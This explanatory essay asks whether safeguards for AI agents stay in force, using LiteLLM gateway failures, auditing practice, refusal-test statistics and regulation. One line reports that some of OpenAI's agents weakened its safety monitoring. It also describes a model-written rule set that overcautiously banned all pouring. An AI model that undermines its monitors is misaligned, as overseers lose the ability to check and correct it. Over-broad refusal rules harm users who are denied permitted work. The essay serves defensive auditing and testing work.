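Errors in translating a rule about meaning into a formal rule affect both methods. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which language models translated ordinary descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 25% to 34% of the translations kept the original meaning. This is a single benchmark of planning problems, so the figure for refund rules could be very different. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules, it turned a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, including watering plants. Another of its rules failed to flag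 heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe. An inspector could prove that the agent obeys such a rule, or a monitor could enforce it perfectly, and the agent could still behave in ways the rule's author didn't intend.

The shop can often replace a question about meaning with a question about whether a record exists. For example, the refund tool could require an entry from a warehouse employee who has examined the return. A reviewer can then verify from the code that no refund goes out without that entry, whichever model the shop uses. The warehouse employee now judges whether the goods were damaged, and the shop has to make sure that the agent can't create the entry itself.

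## Do agent safeguards stay in force?

A reviewer may prove that the shop cannot issue a refund above $100 without approval. If the shop later upgrades a library or switches to a new model, the proof still holds for the code the reviewer read, but the shop no longer runs exactly that system. A runtime test can go out of date in the same way, because it shows only what the system did on the day of the test.

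LiteLLM is an open-source gateway between a company's programs and language model providers. Companies use it to cap spending, filter text and restrict tools. Some of its controls have stopped working or never worked, and these failures are unusually well documented. Users report faults in public and the developers publish detailed release notes, so outsiders can often trace a fault from the first complaint to the repair.

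### A $50 budget and a $764.78 bill

One user set a $50 budget in LiteLLM and spent $764.78 before anyone noticed, according to Theory Delta's *Your LLM gateway will silently overspend your budget and bypass your guardrails* (2026), a collection of faults that users reported on GitHub. LiteLLM gave no error or alert.

Theory Delta lists this case among faults that appear when many requests arrive at once. LiteLLM recorded spending by reading the running total, adding the cost of the latest request and writing back the result. If two $1 requests finished together when the total was $10, LiteLLM would read $10 for each and record $11 instead of $12. Requests that arrive together can also pass the budget check before LiteLLM has counted any of them. In one reproduction, five simultaneous requests used 663 tokens despite a limit of 100 a minute, because the count was still zero when each was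 checked.

That reproduction shows the fault was real, but not that it caused the $764.78 bill. Theory Delta's account of the bill names the software library the user called but doesn't mention how many requests ran at once. Two other faults on the list could also produce a large overspend. LiteLLM didn't apply a user's personal budget to a team's access keys, and it didn't count requests sent through certain "pass-through" routes.

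LiteLLM has since changed how it counts spending. LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* explains that the gateway estimates the most a request could cost and reserves that amount before sending the request to the provider. If the reservation would exceed the budget, the gateway rejects the request. Once the gateway knows the actual cost, it replaces the reservation with that amount. It can therefore no longer approve five simultaneous requests against the same remaining dollar. Reservation is on by default, and LiteLLM was already refining it in version 1.84.0, in spring 2026.

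Some gaps remain, most of which the documentation describes openly:

- **No database:** If an administrator sets an overall budget but runs LiteLLM without a database, the gateway logs one warning at startup and then serves requests past the limit.
- **Batch jobs:** A batch request names a file of prompts instead of containing them, so the gateway can't price the job in advance.
- **Stale totals:** The gateway keeps its running total in Redis, a fast data store. If Redis restarts from an old copy, the total can fall below the true figure. A stricter setting checks the database as well, but it is off by default.
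- **Team keys:** A personal budget still has no effect on a team's key. Version 1.94.0 briefly enforced it and version 1.95.0 stopped, so behavior that a user reported as a bug is now the documented design.

An upgrade can also make an old setting ineffective. LiteLLM once used a setting named "max_end_user_budget" to cap what each customer could spend. The current version doesn't enforce it, so administrators have to replace it with a setting that has a slightly different name. A reviewer who found the old line in a settings file would reasonably conclude that customers had a spending cap, even if none was in force.

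Newer versions have also introduced faults. According to LiteLLM's *v1.84.4*, the job that resets budgets at the end of each period had been failing silently since version 1.84.0 for every key created in the web interface. As a result, the gateway repeatedly stopped enforcing those keys' budgets for short periods.

### Guardrails that never ran

Theory Delta also cites a report that LiteLLM's web interface displayed guardrails administrators had set up there, but the gateway never invoked them. It is unclear whether LiteLLM has fixed this fault. Its release notes for version 1.79.3 list a fix that makes guardrail edits in the interface take effect in the running program, but they don't connect the fix to this report, and Theory Delta still listed the fault in March 2026. An administrator could check an installation by sending a request that the guardrail should block.

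The history is clearer for guardrails that an administrator attaches to a particular model. The gateway ran such a guardrail only if its name was in a list sent with the request, and one function added the name. michelligabriele (2026), a contributor to the project, found in *fix(proxy): model-level guardrails not executing for non-streaming post_call* that the gateway called this function for responses delivered piece by piece but not for those delivered whole. For whole responses, it therefore skipped the guardrail without an error. An earlier fix had covered only the checks that run before the model is called. LiteLLM merged the second fix on March 18, 2026.

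Code inspection could have found this fault, because one path contained a step that a parallel path lacked. PeX searched the Linux kernel for the same pattern. After the repair, another fault made the gateway run these guardrails more than once before each call. LiteLLM's *v1.88.3* corrects that later fault.

Another fault in LiteLLM could have affected the refund agent directly. Administrators could set a list of permitted tools for a team, an organization or a user, but the gateway ignored the list. According to LiteLLM's *v1.100.0*, those restricted this way could still call every tool on the servers they had access to. If the shop had used such a list to limit a new agent to order lookups, the agent could still have called a refund tool on the same server. Version 1.100.0 enforces the lists, and LiteLLM warns that teams may now lose tools they had been using.

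Sometimes an administrator removes a safeguard by accident. In *Fixing a Frustrating Bug in LiteLLM Guardrails*, Prasad describes a filter that used custom patterns to find text it should hide or block. Switching the filter from hiding to blocking seemed to make it stricter, but when an administrator did this, LiteLLM saved the new mode and deleted all the patterns. Prasad changed the code to keep them.

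These cases can't show how often agent controls fail, because people report failures but rarely report a budget that worked. They also don't show that LiteLLM is worse than its competitors, because a company that keeps its bug reports private could have the same faults without outsiders knowing.

### An upgrade that stopped the billing

In June 2026, FutureSearch, which sells research by AI agents, stopped charging its customers for six and a half days without noticing, according to the company's *LiteLLM made us accidentally make our product free for a week* (2026).

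FutureSearch tagged each model call to identify the customer's task. LiteLLM recorded the tag with the cost of the call. When a task finished, a billing program added up the costs with that tag and deducted the total from the customer's balance. On June 4, FutureSearch upgraded LiteLLM for an unrelated fix, and its tests passed.

The new version included a security feature that removed tags unless an administrator had allowed them, because a malicious caller could use a false tag to charge someone else. The model calls still succeeded, but the billing program found no costs for any task. It logged "no cost data found" and exited normally. In the 24 hours before the company discovered the fault, LiteLLM served 74,636 requests costing $1,507.95, and none of their records had a tag.

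An engineer found the problem by accident while looking up the cost of an experiment. The company had many alerts for spending that rose too fast, but none for recorded spending that fell to zero. The refund agent's approval step needs the same kind of alert. If employees normally approve 40 large refunds a day and suddenly receive no requests, the most likely explanation may be that refunds are bypassing the approval step.

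The relevant change was in LiteLLM, so reading LiteLLM's code or release notes could have revealed the fault, but rereading FutureSearch's own code would not have. The release notes listed the change as breaking, and the gateway logged a warning each time it removed a tag, but nobody at FutureSearch noticed either.

Before repairing the fault, the company added an alert for low recorded spending and made the billing program raise an error when it found no costs. Because the fault was still present, the company could confirm that both alarms went off. Any team can run a similar test by switching off a safeguard in a test copy of its system and checking that someone receives an alert.

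### What the scan of 395 repositories measured

In Theory Delta's *State of Agent Governance 2026*, the group describes silent failure as the default for agent controls. Part of its evidence is a scan of 395 public repositories, which it found by searching GitHub for agents' configuration files. It reports these results among others:

| What the scan looked for | Repositories where it was found |
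|---|---|
| Agent scripts or code that suppress errors | 126 of 216 (58%) |
| No mention of safety boundaries in the agent's configuration | 117 of 216 (54%) |
| Safety boundaries for some coding tools but not for others | 28 of 74 (38%) |
| Text in configuration files that resembles a password or key | 42 of 215 (20%) |

The denominators are smaller than 395 because many repositories lacked the files that a check needed. (Theory Delta reverses this at one point, stating that 55% of the repositories had no general configuration file to scan, when 55% is the share that had one.)

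The scan measures how often certain text appears in public configuration files, which doesn't establish whether any safeguard worked. The check for safety boundaries looks for keywords, so it could flag a refund agent that has a sound approval step in its code but no safety language in its configuration, and it would pass an agent with a long list of rules that nothing enforces. Theory Delta acknowledges that it measured configuration, not consequences, and that companies' private repositories may be better managed. Of its 151 checks, 64 concern things that public repositories can't reliably reveal.

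The claim about silent failure therefore rests on Theory Delta's case studies, which it selected because something had gone wrong. It marks only three of the 16 claims on its LiteLLM page as tested. It also offers its own scanner, so it has an interest in showing that such problems are common. Still, LiteLLM's fixes and release notes confirm that several similar faults were real, so the case studies are a useful list of things to test.

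### Design and operating effectiveness

To decide how far they can rely on a company's controls, financial auditors assess design and operation separately. A control has an effective design if it would achieve its purpose when people and software carry it out as intended. It has operating effectiveness if it works that way throughout the period under audit. SOC 2 reports on cloud companies' controls use the same distinction. A "type 1" report covers design at a single date, and a "type 2" report also covers operation over a period of months.

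The refund check could fail in its design or in its operation. A limit on single refunds is poorly designed if the shop wants to control the total, because three refunds of $90 can pass. A daily limit per customer is better designed, but it is not operating effectively if the gateway only logs violations. Code inspection can provide most of the evidence about design, but evidence about operation has to come from the live system and cover the whole period.

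In *Runtime Guardrails Are Only as Good as They Are Effective*, Brown (2026) draws a similar distinction for agents between having a guardrail in place, which is a fact about the system's architecture, and claiming that it works, which requires evidence of how reliably it works and under what conditions. Brown recommends that a company state the required behavior precisely enough to test, define the range of situations the agent will meet, run tests that include attacks, and produce results that someone with no stake in the outcome can interpret. Brown runs a firm that sells such assessments, but the LiteLLM cases provide good independent support for the distinction.

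Brown also describes a research system, Proof-of-Guardrail, that uses secure hardware to produce cryptographic evidence that a particular guardrail ran. Its developers acknowledge that the guardrail can still make mistakes and that attackers can get around it.

### Evidence an auditor could request

An outside auditor who wanted to know whether the shop's refund limit had stayed in force could ask for four things, in this order:

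1. Evidence that the deployed system matches the one that reviewers inspected.
2. A live test in which the system refuses a harmless request that breaks the rule.
3. A comparison of the system's records with those of an independent observer.
4. Evidence that the shop repeated these checks after every change to the model, code or settings.

The first step is to check that the running version matches the inspected one, because otherwise the inspection describes a different system. The shop can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the files that reviewers approved and compare it with a fingerprint of the files on its servers. The comparison should cover the shop's own code, the libraries and the gateway, since the same settings file can have a different effect under a new version of LiteLLM. It should also cover the live settings, which can drift from the declared ones or leave a rule in a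 mode that only reports violations.

For the live test, the shop could ask its agent to refund $150 on a dummy order paid for with the shop's own card. If the safeguard fails to refuse, the money goes back to the shop. Toyoda and colleagues required a similar refusal before they measured any control. The tester should also request a $50 refund and confirm that it goes through, because a gateway that refuses everything would pass the first test. Sending several requests at once would help detect the kind of counting fault that LiteLLM had.

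The live test covers a few requests on one day, so the auditor needs records for the rest of the period. The auditor can compare the payment provider's statement with the approvals and check that no payment followed a refusal. FutureSearch had an equivalent record throughout its billing failure, because the model providers kept charging it while its own system deducted almost nothing. Regularly comparing those charges with the deductions would have exposed the fault.

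The records and the monitor also need protection from the agent. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring. The shop should run the monitor under an account that the agent can't use, and send a copy of each log entry to a system where the agent can't edit or delete it. An auditor can test the monitor's protection by using the agent's credentials to try to change a setting on a test copy.

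The shop can't easily repeat the tests after every change, because it doesn't make all the changes itself. In *Project limits not being respected*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer describes setting a $1 limit on a test project. The customer received a warning email but could still make calls, despite having understood from the documentation that the limit would stop further calls. This one user's report doesn't establish what had changed. But a shop that relied on such a limit could lose it without changing anything itself, so it should also run the refusal test on a schedule, perhaps every day.

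### What 300 clean tests can establish

Suppose the shop sends 300 forbidden requests and the safeguard refuses every one. If each request has the same probability p of getting through, and the results are independent, the probability of 300 refusals in a row is

(1 − p)^300.

For p = 1%, this comes to about 4.9%. If the true failure rate were 1% or higher, a clean result would happen less than one time in 20. This is the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, which here gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/300, or 1%, with 95% confidence.

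| True failure rate | Chance that all 300 tests pass |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.01% | 97% |

A clean result is weak evidence against rarer failures. A safeguard that fails once in 1,000 requests would pass all 300 tests about three times in four. If the shop received 10,000 requests for large refunds a year, that safeguard would let about ten through without approval. The shop would need about 3,000 clean tests to lower the bound to 0.1%.

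Even the 1% bound holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real requests. Sending the same $150 request 300 times to a fixed check is close to running one test, because the code does the same thing each time. Those repeats wouldn't reveal a fault in how the check handles foreign currency. A budget counter could also handle 300 requests correctly one after another, yet fail when requests arrive at the same time.

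Attackers break the assumption deliberately. Suppose the shop uses a model-based guardrail, and one wording in 10,000 causes it to allow a forbidden refund. A random sample of 300 wordings would miss the weakness 97% of the time, but an attacker who found that wording could use it every time. Testers can look for such wordings, but if they find none, they still can't estimate a failure rate, because nobody knows how the next attacker will search.

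A change to the system also breaks the assumption. FutureSearch's billing system made 265 deductions on June 3, the day before the upgrade, and two on June 5. No number of successful deductions before the upgrade would have been evidence about the new version.

Sampling is most useful for safeguards whose decisions vary, such as a model-based guardrail or an employee who approves refunds. For fixed code, a few well-chosen tests and good evidence that nothing has changed are often more useful than hundreds of random requests. AS 2201, the US standard for auditing companies' financial controls, already allows an auditor to rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control if the control hasn't changed since and the company's controls over program changes still work. For an agent, the auditor would also have to check that the libraries, the gateway and any model that takes part in the decision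 haven't changed.

### What current rules require

The White House said on December 3, 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. They also agreed to form internal safety teams, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. It is too early to know whether the auditors will have to test safeguards in live systems. The commitments are voluntary and don't cover other businesses that build agents on these companies' models.

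The EU's AI Act sets more specific duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must test such a system before putting it on the market, build it so that it can log events automatically, and monitor its performance throughout its lifetime. If someone substantially modifies the system, it needs a new assessment of its compliance with the Act. These duties fit the auditors' distinction fairly well, since the assessment before release mainly concerns design and the later monitoring concerns operation. Most of the duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

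For hiring, credit and most of the other high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider can carry out the assessment without an outside auditor. The Act also doesn't specifically require a refusal test on the live system or a comparison with an independent record. An ordinary refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so a shop that wanted this evidence from a supplier would have to ask for it in the contract.
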